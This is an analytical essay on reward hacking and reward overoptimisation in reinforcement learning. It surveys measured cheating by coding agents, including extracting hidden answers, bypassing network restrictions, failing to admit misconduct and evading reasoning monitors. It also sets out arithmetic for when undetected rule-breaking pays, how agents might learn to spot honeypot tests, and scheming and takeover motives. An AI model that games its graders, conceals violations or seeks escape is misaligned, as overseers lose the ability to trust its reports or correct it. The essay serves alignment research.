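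Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't alone explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for good answers and partly for noise that raises the score. The expected gold score rises by a fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the rise in the proxy score, or half if the variances are equal, so it never falls. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy goes wrong in some more systematic way at high scores.

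These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, and later work has broadly confirmed their results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the outputs, their quality again followed the curve found for reinforcement learning. The formula for that curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

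Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

In one model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and the highest of N such rewards grows like √log N. A divergence of K lets the policy choose from about exp(K) candidates, but M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so increasing the divergence beyond about log M brings no benefit. The gain from a limited data set therefore grows like √log M, and doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, such as from a thousand to a trillion.

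The researchers tested how the formula depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well even with a third of the labels randomly changed, although for the smallest proxies log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M. The gold standard was again a model, and the researchers selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. Nobody has yet checked the rule with human judges and full policy training.

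### Means treated as ends

A reward can also mislead because the people who provide it think ahead and approve of steps that usually lead to success. The agent then earns reward for taking those steps whether or not success follows. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how poor the results can be in an environment with three states.

The agent starts in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to a waypoint, where the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the waiting state. Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average: 100 in the waiting state, one at the waypoint and one at the goal. The total reward is 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result. Under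 the worst possible policy, the agent goes to the waypoint and stays there, receiving −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the waypoint, where it is 1 instead of −1. The full cycle earns a proxy reward of 101 in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. Staying at the waypoint earns 1 per step. The agent that maximises the proxy reward therefore stays there forever and gets the worst possible true reward, although the proxy reward at the waypoint is only a hundredth of that at the goal.

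Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of a state's reward and its value, or expected future reward:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

In the example, the waypoint's value is about 97 higher than that of the waiting state, and the goal's is about 99 higher, so someone who judges states by their prospects will consider the waypoint almost as good as the goal. Even with β = 0.03, the proxy reward is 1.94 per step at the waypoint, compared with 1.00 per step for the full cycle. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε lead to the worst outcome.

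Standard methods of learning from human feedback can produce this mixture. They assume that a person who compares two short stretches of behaviour adds up the rewards in each. If the person also considers where each stretch leads, these methods count expected future reward as reward earned within the stretch. In the extreme case, where people compare single steps and the learner has unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

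Ibarz and colleagues (2018) saw a similar failure when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting the learned reward for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that is rewarded whenever a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end these rewards, so the therapist might keep prompting short abstentions and never move on to longer ones. Similarly, an agent rewarded for steps towards its own shutdown might stay on to repeat them.

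The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in other environments where the agent can't often revisit the most rewarding states but can return at will to a promising state with little true reward. A coding agent rewarded for the fraction of tests passed could collect that reward repeatedly if it came after every edit, but not if it came only once, at the end of the episode. Designers can sometimes reward progress safely. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add such rewards without changing which policies are best.

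### Measured rates in current models

Recent coding agents often find routes to a high score that their developers didn't intend. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features the way a real user would. Every leading agent passes nearly all the visible tests, but a gap remains on the hidden ones, and it is larger for smaller models. The researchers use this gap to measure reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary bad engineering, which may be why the smaller models do worse.

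*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it examines the agents' working records. The study sought tasks that a model solves only some of the time, since tasks with a constant result teach it little. On hard problems, the leading models tended to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. If a model solves a task only when it cheats, an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces the cheating.

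The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and attacked systems unrelated to the task. When asked, they named their misconduct and called it wrong less than half the time. Stronger models didn't cheat more than weaker ones, and the institute attributes the differences between models mainly to training. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's cheated more often, according to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*.

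Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

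| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these estimates a robust measurement. Every row covers the same model and the same runs, so the largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest only because the evaluators scored cheating differently in each row.

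Two newer projects compare models from many developers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built CheatBench, which places a file with a ready-made answer where the agent may find it. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* summarises the first results, which cover ten categories of tasks. Nobody had explicitly told the models not to use the file. Cheating rates depended heavily on the task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of game tasks but in every task that involved writing complex reports or answering knowledge questions. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports later figures.

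The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

| Developer | CheatBench, first results | CheatBench, later results | Gray Swan |
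|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48.2% (Astra) | – | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | – | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | – | 75% (Gemini) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 81.5% (Grok 4.6) | 78% (Grok) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The rates depend on what counts as cheating, and opening an answer file that nobody has forbidden is a mild offence. Still, Google's and xAI's models do badly on both tests and Claude Opus 5.5 does well on both, so the differences between developers are probably real. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructing a model to do its own work sometimes helps.

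The lowest cheating rates are the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it is in a test, and that it is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A rate of 0.8% could therefore reflect honest work, better concealment, or good behaviour that depends on the model noticing the test. METR similarly warned that it might become more worried if GPT-5.6 Sol's successors showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating would matter beyond the inflated scores, since learning to cheat led to deception and sabotage in Anthropic's experiments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

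### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

Skalse and colleagues conclude that anyone who optimises a reward function can prevent hacking only by restricting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. One obvious way is to penalise behaviour unlike the examples the reward model learned from, where its scores are least reliable. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes expects reward models to give strange scores to unfamiliar behaviour and reinforcement learning to exploit those scores. He grants that the penalty might prevent this, but argues that it would also prevent the AI from having new ideas, because good new ideas are unfamiliar too.

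Gao and colleagues tested a related measure, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would have. For a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better than without the penalty, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. The result gives Byrnes some support, because the penalty limited how far the policy moved without steering it towards better answers.

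The formula from Aouad and colleagues roughly estimates how much novelty the data can justify. The permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, but a judge that had learned what made certain answers good could assess a new one with much less data.

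### Pessimistic reward estimates

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a more flexible remedy, which is to estimate the uncertainty of each predicted reward and subtract a multiple of it from the prediction. The commenter's rule of thumb is five standard deviations. Suppose the coding agent expects a reward of 0.80 from a routine repair, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 1.00 from rewriting the whole module, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The pessimistic estimates are 0.70 for the repair and 0.50 for the rewrite, so the agent chooses the repair.

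In answer to Byrnes's objection, the commenter argues that the agent can reduce its uncertainty by investigating safely. The agent could try the rewrite on a copy of the project and have someone inspect the result. If its estimate became 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the pessimistic value would rise to 0.80 and the agent would choose the rewrite. The agent would have to wait for evidence before acting on a new idea, but it wouldn't have to abandon the idea. The commenter compares this to an animal exploring cautiously or a person running a small experiment first. This approach requires an agent that can list the hypotheses it is unsure about and weigh the risks of testing them, which a single reward number can't direct it to do.

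The commenter considers this form of the problem solved and cites work on the *optimiser's curse*, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues (2023) that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward estimate can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour. In practice, researchers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and checking where their scores differ. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Comparing scores doesn't reveal a mistake that all the models share, and a shared mistake is likely if they were all trained on judgements from people fooled by the same trick.

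Whether safe investigation works depends on what the agent learns from it. If the agent tries rewriting the tests on a copy of the project, the tests pass every time. After a few trials, the agent is almost certain that this strategy earns a proxy reward of 1, so a pessimistic estimate no longer discourages it. A person who read the code could correct the estimate by providing evidence about the intended goal. If the strategy also deceived that person, further trials would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

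## What penalties for detected rule-breaking teach

A developer who finds a coding agent rewriting its tests will probably add a penalty for doing so, but the grader, whether a person or a program, can apply the penalty only when it notices the rewriting. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying and stealing therefore looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying and stealing. He expects the agent to end up wanting only to avoid getting caught.

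### Equal observations, equal rewards

A behaviourist reward gives an honest episode and a dishonest one the same score if the grader observes the same things in both.

Penalties for detected lies don't favour an honest policy, which never lies, over a selective policy, which lies only when the grader won't notice. Both tell the truth whenever the grader would catch a lie, so they earn the same in those episodes. In the other episodes, the selective policy lies without penalty. If its lies gain it nothing, the two policies tie and training favours neither. If its lies make the work look better, for instance by claiming that the agent checked a case it skipped, the selective policy earns more and training favours it.

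According to Byrnes, the reward function reinforces "follow rules" inconsistently, because some violations go unpunished, but it consistently reinforces "follow rules unless we can get away with it". He adds that an agent can't learn to want to follow rules without sometimes breaking them, and that graders can't catch every violation, including subtle borderline ones.

The point that an agent has to break rules first applies best to one that learns everything from reward. A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits from human text, many of them good. Byrnes accepts this but expects the influence of those habits to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

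### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule unnoticed, loses c if the grader notices, and earns 0 by following the rule. If the grader notices with probability p, breaking the rule earns on average

(1 − p)g − pc

Suppose a violation earns the agent g if it goes undetected and loses it c if it is detected, which happens with probability p. Breaking the rule then raises expected reward when p is below g/(g + c). With g = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 10%, so a grader that detected a fifth of all violations at random would be good enough, because each violation would lower the agent's reward by 1.0 on average.

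However, the chance of detection usually depends on the kind of violation. A grader may notice almost every altered test file but miss almost all exaggeration in written summaries. Suppose the grader catches 99% of violations in half of all situations and 1% in the other half.

| Policy | Reward where detection is 99% | Reward where detection is 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always break the rules | −8.90 | 0.90 | −4.00 |
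| Never break the rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break them only where detection is 1% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The average detection rate here is 50%, five times the threshold, yet the best policy still breaks the rules half the time. Under the exponential update with step size 1, a selective policy that starts with odds of 1 to 99 relative to the honest policy becomes equally likely after about ten steps.

The selective policy requires the agent to tell the two halves apart, and an agent that can't do this does best by following the rules everywhere. If an agent guesses correctly with probability a, each violation it risks earns 0.90a − 8.90(1 − a) on average, which is positive only when a is above about 91%. The same grader therefore trains agents below that accuracy to follow the rules and agents above it to break them selectively.

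A larger penalty affects training only when it is actually applied. In the poorly monitored half, any penalty above 99 would make rule-breaking unprofitable. But if the grader catches one violation in a thousand, a run with 200 violations has an 82% chance of containing no detections. In a run without detections, the agent receives only the gains from rule-breaking, however large the penalty.

Large penalties also magnify the grader's false alarms. Let q be the probability that the grader wrongly punishes an agent that followed the rule. Rule-breaking then pays when

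p < (g + qc) / (g + c)

As c grows, this threshold falls towards q but never below it. If honest work is penalised 2% of the time and well-concealed cheating only 1% of the time, no penalty is large enough to favour honesty, and raising the penalty favours cheating more. This could easily happen if graders mark down a coding agent that openly reports an unfinished case but pass one that doesn't mention it.

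### Statements and the beliefs behind them

In his written debate with himself, Byrnes applies similar reasoning to honesty about beliefs. Suppose graders reward an agent for saying X when it believes X. Sooner or later, the agent says X when it is only 95% sure and gets the same reward. Then it says X when it is 90% sure, and so on. The pessimist in the debate concludes that the agent's value function will come to favour saying X, whatever the agent's state of mind. The agent's preferences would then concern only the outside world, leaving its thoughts almost unconstrained.

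An agent might prevent the slide by deliberately avoiding certain experiences, but Byrnes thinks thoughts are much harder to avoid than actions. An agent can hardly avoid sometimes becoming slightly less sure of something.

The agent doesn't always learn to say X however low its confidence, because a less confident agent is wrong more often and a grader may notice its mistakes. Suppose the agent's confidence b is accurate, so its statements are false with probability 1 − b, and the grader spots a false statement with probability d. The probability of a penalty is then (1 − b)d. With the same gain and penalty as before, saying X earns more reward on average than saying nothing as long as (1 − b)d is below 10%. If the grader spots half of all false statements, the agent does best to say X only when it is more than 80% sure. If the grader spots fewer than one in ten, saying X earns more on average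 even when the agent is certain that X is false.

Checking facts can teach an agent to be accurate, at least on questions that graders can check. It can't separate a sincere statement from an insincere one that happens to be true, because that would require a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs.

Some behaviour of current models fits this pattern. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes models that try to make their output look good when the work is sloppy or incomplete. The problem appears mostly on tasks that are large or difficult, that fall outside routine software engineering, or whose results a program can't easily check. Models are also less competent at many of these tasks, so weak detection may not be the only cause. Poor ability could explain the sloppy work, but it less easily explains why the models tend not to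 mention their cheating afterwards, even to users who would obviously want to know.

### Tests that tempt the agent

Developers could set up fake opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and penalise the agent for taking them. For example, if an agent is given several apparent chances to copy itself onto the internet and is penalised for each attempt, it might learn to dislike escaping.

Byrnes thinks the agent would learn to recognise the tests. He compares it to a prisoner who has tried to escape a few times and been harshly punished each time. Later a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside is about to take the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. Byrnes thinks it would be absurd to expect the man to sit in the empty prison and wait for the police, as he would if punishment had removed his desire to escape. Byrnes added the example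 in December 2025, about five months after publishing the post.

Byrnes explains this by saying that the agent has separate concepts for breaking rules successfully, which it likes, and breaking rules and getting caught, which it dislikes. When it falls for a test, it classes what it did as getting caught. The penalty corrects its belief about that situation, but it still likes breaking rules successfully. Byrnes compares this to his own liking for good scones. A bad scone teaches him that this particular scone was bad, and may make him inspect the next one more closely, but he still likes good scones.

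The prisoner analogy is weaker than it looks, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, for reasons unrelated to the prison's penalties. An agent in training may have no such prior desire. If every escape attempt during its training was penalised, it has never experienced a successful one, and no examples of the concept Byrnes describes have been rewarded.

In Byrnes's debate, the optimist suggests testing the agent early, while it is too weak to tell a fake opportunity to escape from a real one, so that every escape attempt is penalised. The pessimist replies that escape is only one of many related behaviours. The agent will also have flattered its graders, chosen convenient descriptions of its work and found borderline cases, and some of this will have been rewarded. He expects the agent to learn from these successes that getting good feedback by stealth is worthwhile,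 and to apply that lesson to escape.

The arithmetic partly supports the optimist. If real opportunities to break the rules carry a 1% risk of detection and the agent can't distinguish them from tests, making one opportunity in eleven a test raises the overall risk to the 10% threshold. With a larger share of tests, training favours not taking any of these opportunities. Once the agent can recognise the tests, the same penalties favour breaking the rules except in tests.

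Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, describes work with OpenAI to train two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, directly against scheming, and discusses how scheming's deceptive nature makes it hard to train away. A model that behaves better in tests after such training may only have become better at recognising tests.

### Simple rules and their exceptions

Training might produce an honest policy if it tends to find simple policies first, because "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules except when nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning already handles exceptions well. For example, MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. He accepts that a preference for simplicity could decide between the two policies when there is no evidence either way. But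 the agent he has in mind has evidence, because it has broken rules unnoticed and received reward for it.

If training is limited, simplicity can favour the honest policy even when the selective policy earns more reward. Suppose simplicity makes the honest policy 1,000 times as common as the selective one at the start. In the earlier example, where half of all situations are poorly monitored, the selective policy earns 0.45 more per step and becomes equally common after about 15 exponential steps. If only 1% of situations are poorly monitored, it earns 0.009 more per step and takes about 770 steps to become equally common. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can keep the honest policy more common indefinitely. With β = 0.1, it remains about eleven times as common as the selective policy even when half of all situations are poorly monitored. Byrnes's reply is therefore strongest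 for long training with weak limits on change, which he expects powerful brain-like systems to need.

Honesty may also not be the simplest policy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because training reinforces widely used patterns of thought more often. Doing whatever scores well is such a goal, and it needs no list of rules.

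The same essay gives a reason to doubt that training would produce a schemer with long-term plans. Such an agent has to keep checking whether good behaviour still serves its plans. If it always does during training, this extra reasoning never changes the agent's behaviour and might disappear. Byrnes's debate considers a similar argument by Pope and Belrose that training would dismantle the machinery of a secret plot and reuse it for something that improves performance. The pessimist points out that language models can remember an obscure street name in Minnesota through billions of unrelated training examples. The optimist objects that the street name lies dormant, whereas a plot would take up computation on every task. The pessimist answers that a plot could lie dormant too, because a policy could behave well out of habit and react only when it noticed a chance to misbehave.

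That answer explains how an inclination to cheat could survive with little effort. It works best for cheating that the agent gets to practise, because each success reinforces the habit of noticing chances to cheat. It works less well for a plan to escape that never comes up in training, because the agent gets no practice at it.

### Graders that improve with the agent

The most serious objection concerns the quality of the graders. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he was most optimistic about training in which the reward function gets smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes says he isn't sure what Christiano had in mind, but guesses he meant that AI assistants would help people monitor the agent. Byrnes originally replied that his argument would still hold because the assistants wouldn't be perfect, and that they would themselves be misaligned and scheming.

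A commenter on the post, apparently Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, disputes both parts. In his list of changes, Byrnes thanks "Rohin" for comments on this passage, and the commenter mentions wanting to use MONA, a training method meant to reduce multi-step reward hacking. Filan (2025) names Shah as one of MONA's authors when introducing a podcast interview about the method.

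In his comment, Shah argues that graders don't need to be perfect, only "good enough that the agent being trained cannot systematically exploit them", which he calls a much lower bar, though still a high one. He also accuses Byrnes of a double standard for treating the hostile AI's abilities as perfect while assuming that any AI on the graders' side has weaknesses.

The detection threshold shows why Shah's bar is the right one for incentives. The incentive to break rules depends on whether the agent can pick out, before it acts, a set of situations in which detection is below the threshold. If a grader misses four violations in five at random, the agent has nothing to exploit, because it can't tell in advance which violations will succeed. But a grader that catches 99% of violations overall still teaches the agent to commit a recognisable type that it always misses. An error that looks random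 to a weak agent may look predictable to a stronger one, so a grader that was good enough may need to improve as the agent does, which is the problem Christiano's proposal addresses.

On the second part, Shah replies that the process can begin with a human, who isn't scheming. The human oversees the first assistant, that assistant helps oversee a slightly stronger one, and so on. Shah says this could go wrong in many ways and doesn't claim it will clearly work.

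Byrnes called the point about starting from a human a valid counterargument to what he had written, although he rejects that approach for other reasons. He rewrote the passage the next day and again about a week into the discussion. In the revised version, he concedes that AI assistants might keep a comparably powerful agent from drifting far towards serious deception. He also gave less prominence to a paragraph describing a smooth path from ordinary behaviour to scheming, which goes from failing to mention a borderline problem, to being hard to understand, to actively covering one's tracks. He now says this paragraph isn't decisive. He kept a short warning that the assistants will be scheming too, but limited it to the case where developers fail to solve the problem.

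Byrnes kept his main conclusion that training still produces an agent that wants to avoid getting caught, as long as the assistants sometimes miss violations. This doesn't fully answer Shah. If violations lose reward on average in every situation the agent can recognise, the occasional undetected lie gives it no reason to lie again. Byrnes's conclusion follows only if the misses form a pattern that the agent can learn, or if a few successes shape its desires more than the average reward would suggest.

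### From small evasions to large ones

Byrnes argues for the latter by comparing the agent to a small child who climbs a play structure, enjoys being high up and sincerely says he would like to go to outer space. His parents can easily stop him from going, but stopping him from wanting to go would be far harder, since they would have to keep him off every hill and tree. Similarly, Byrnes argues, an agent that has earned reward for trivial violations may come to want to escape, even if it never gets a chance. He asks what the agent would do if it were sure of success, so having assistants that reliably prevent escape doesn't settle the question.

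People don't always generalise about dishonesty the way children generalise about heights. Many people tell white lies but would refuse to commit fraud even if they were certain to get away with it. Byrnes could reply that social instincts hold them back. He thinks those instincts respond to a person's own thoughts, and that an agent trained on behaviourist rewards would lack them. That reply is fair, but it also weakens the examples of the child and the prisoner, who have the same instincts. His debate itself includes a warning against applying human intuitions to such agents without great care.

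A drop in visible misconduct doesn't show that training has made an agent honest. Byrnes agrees that o3 lies a good deal, but says its lies are so obvious that developers know how to train them away. An agent would stop telling obvious lies whether it had become honest or had only learned which lies are obvious.

What an agent learns from an undetected violation may also depend on its motive at the time. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a fairly harmless motive for reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. If that motive is prominent when the model finds a hack, training might strengthen it instead of a more dangerous one. The proposal is speculative, but it identifies a gap in the argument that small violations lead to escape, because the same rewarded hack could strengthen quite different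 motives.

These motives can lead to very different behaviour outside training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes agents that care about scoring well from "classic schemers", whose goals require control of the world's resources. It describes the score-seekers as safer in many ways, partly because separate copies generally don't share a common goal.

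## What a trained policy ends up pursuing

A policy that scores highly isn't necessarily trying to score highly. *Physics of RL* describes an extreme case, a policy that has memorised a table of good actions for every training task and so earns full reward without representing reward. Another policy could earn the same reward by working out what the grader checks and aiming for that. The two would behave alike in training, but on an unfamiliar task the table would be useless, while the second policy would look for something to treat as a grader.

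### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward probably won't be the main goal of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the policy-gradient update, reward is a number that scales a change to the network. The agent doesn't have to perceive or want that number.

Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later learns what the button does, it could seize the button and press it, but Turner sees no reason to expect this, because training has strengthened only routines about rubbish. If the AI had already been thinking about the button while it worked, a press would have strengthened those thoughts too. Turner accepts that an agent could come to want reward in this way, but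 he doesn't think it is the default.

He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. A coding agent would meet this definition if it chose broken code that passes the tests over working code that fails them.

Textbooks contain proofs that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but these proofs require the agent to explore everything. Turner gives the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that met the proofs' conditions would eventually send the agent there to take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so the proofs don't settle what a real agent will pursue. If an agent never tampers with its reward, for example, it gets no reinforcement for tampering.

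Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without a model of the world, such as REINFORCE and PPO. This excludes the planners that interest Byrnes, because they use a value function when planning.

### Replies to Turner

One early respondent accepted Turner's description of the update but rejected his forecast. The respondent argued that if an agent understands its situation well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will earn more reward than "try to complete the task" whenever the two differ, so training should favour it over time. An agent would keep the goal of completing the task only if the reward matched task completion perfectly, which is a very strong condition.

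Even a small mismatch could matter. Suppose 2% of the coding agent's tasks contain a faulty test that rejects correct code. An agent that aims at the test result writes code that passes the faulty tests, and earns 0.02 more reward per task on average than one that always writes correct code. Under the exponential update with step size 1, this policy would rise from 1% to 50% in about 230 steps. But an agent could earn the same extra reward without desiring reward, if it had a habit of reading the tests and satisfying whatever they check.

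Another reply concerned the order in which an agent learns. If reward and task completion always coincide in its first few tasks, the agent might come to want either or both, and the commenter thought it hard to predict which. An agent that understood its situation by the time they stopped coinciding might already have a goal to protect.

Evidence from human motives is also disputed. Turner observes that some people strongly value the activation of their own reward circuits and many value it weakly, so learning to value reward is possible but not inevitable. A critic replied that much of human motivation, such as the fear of death or the wish for one's children to succeed, is hard to explain if all desires come from reinforcement learning. If so, human indifference to reward is weak evidence about agents that learn from reward alone.

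Other readers thought the essay was criticising a mistake that few specialists still made. They pointed out that *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had already argued that nobody knows how to train an agent to optimise a specified reward. Part of the disagreement was about wording, and one commenter proposed always saying whether "optimisation target" refers to the training algorithm or to the policy. The update formula shows only what the algorithm optimises.

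### Motivations that fit the same training

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to organise the possible aims of a trained policy, which they called the *behavioural selection model*. They consider cognitive patterns, meaning any pieces of reasoning or motivation that can drive an AI's behaviour, and draw a graph of what each pattern's actions cause. A simplified version for the coding agent is a chain:

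edits to the code → tests pass → reward → influence on the deployed model → long-term power

Training keeps a pattern if its actions lead to the fourth item in the chain, influence on the deployed model. A pattern that aims at any point in the chain can lead to that influence.

| Motivation | What it aims for | Why training keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Kludge | A mixture of early items, such as passing tests or flattering the user | In the training tasks, these aims happen to lead to reward |
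| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence on the deployed model | It aims at selection or at something very close to it |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that needs power | It has to be selected before it can get power |

The highest-scoring versions of all these motivations produce the same behaviour in training, including reward hacking wherever that increases reward. In deployment, their behaviour may differ. A schemer might disable oversight or influence the training of later models. A kludge is a set of habits tuned to the training tasks, so it probably can't carry out an ambitious strategy it has never practised. Evidence that a model cheats on tests is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous it would be with more power.

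If several motivations earn the same reward, other influences must determine which of them the policy learns. The model's term for these influences is *implicit priors*. They include a bias towards simple goals, the tendency of unused reasoning to fade, and the habits the network had before reinforcement learning began.

Developers try to set those starting habits by training a model to follow a written description of a character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and then rewarded it for breaking its rules. Character training slowed one of the two kinds of rule-breaking they rewarded, but prevented neither. Starting habits may still affect which motivation a model ends up with when several earn equal reward, but these results suggest that such habits are a weak defence when the reward consistently favours something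 else.

The model leaves out some causes. One of its authors later wrote that the most important omission is reflection, because an AI may change its goals by thinking about them, and that reflection might even be the main source of AI motivations. He compared AI systems to people, whose motives depend heavily on culture as well as natural selection. AI systems that share memories, communicate and keep learning after deployment could develop goals that training never selected. Current systems tend to lose coherence over very long tasks, which limits this process for now.

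### Fitness-seekers

"Reward-seeker" normally means an agent that wants a high reward in its current episode. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research argues that the same reasons for expecting such agents also apply to agents with slightly different goals. One possibility is an agent that cares only about the return on its current action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. When there is no discounting and the only reward arrives at the end of the episode, every action has the same return, and this agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker. Its actions have less reason to cooperate in a takeover, though, because each one serves only its own return. According to the essay, this protection is not very reliable. An action that gained control of the reward system could reward all the earlier ones while giving up almost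 nothing, and a slight inclination to do so might be enough for the earlier actions to cooperate.

An *influence-seeker* instead wants to shape the behaviour of the deployed model and will give up reward to do it. Developers might tell the two apart by truthfully offering a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container. A reward-seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting would end its influence.

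The test works only if the model believes the offer. If developers train against failures, they may produce a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, or an influence-seeker that passes. A company could keep the test out of training and refuse to deploy models that fail, but it might then fall behind its competitors.

How dangerous a reward-seeker is also depends on what it regards as an episode. An agent that expects its reward after writing one short program has little time to seize power. A takeover could be a practical way to raise the score of an agent that treats its whole deployment as one episode. Reflecting on what it wants could also make an agent care more about the long term. Wanting reward now gives it little reason to preserve that desire for the future, so even a weak long-term goal might win out.

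### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* proposes a model of when reasoning about reward should beat task-specific methods. The model starts from the *skill gap*, the difference in success between attempts that reason about the grader and attempts that don't. Each approach also has a *learnability*, which determines how quickly it improves with practice, and a *transfer* rate, which determines how much practice on one task carries over to others. Both the habit of reasoning about the grader and the skill of doing so successfully can transfer.

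In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. As a rough illustration, the ordinary policy gradient in the coding example took about 270 steps to raise a strategy from 1% to 50% when it earned 0.2 more than its rival. If that strategy is to reason about the grader, and the task-specific method earns as much after 100 steps of practice, then with only one task the advantage disappears before the reasoning becomes common.

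Now spread the same training over three tasks. Each task-specific method gets a third of the practice and needs 300 steps to catch up. If reasoning about the grader transfers fully, it benefits from practice on every task and still reaches 50% after 270 steps, so it gets there in time. The number of tasks it needs depends on how rare it was at the start:

| Starting probability | Steps to reach 50% | Tasks needed |
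|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 270 | 3 |
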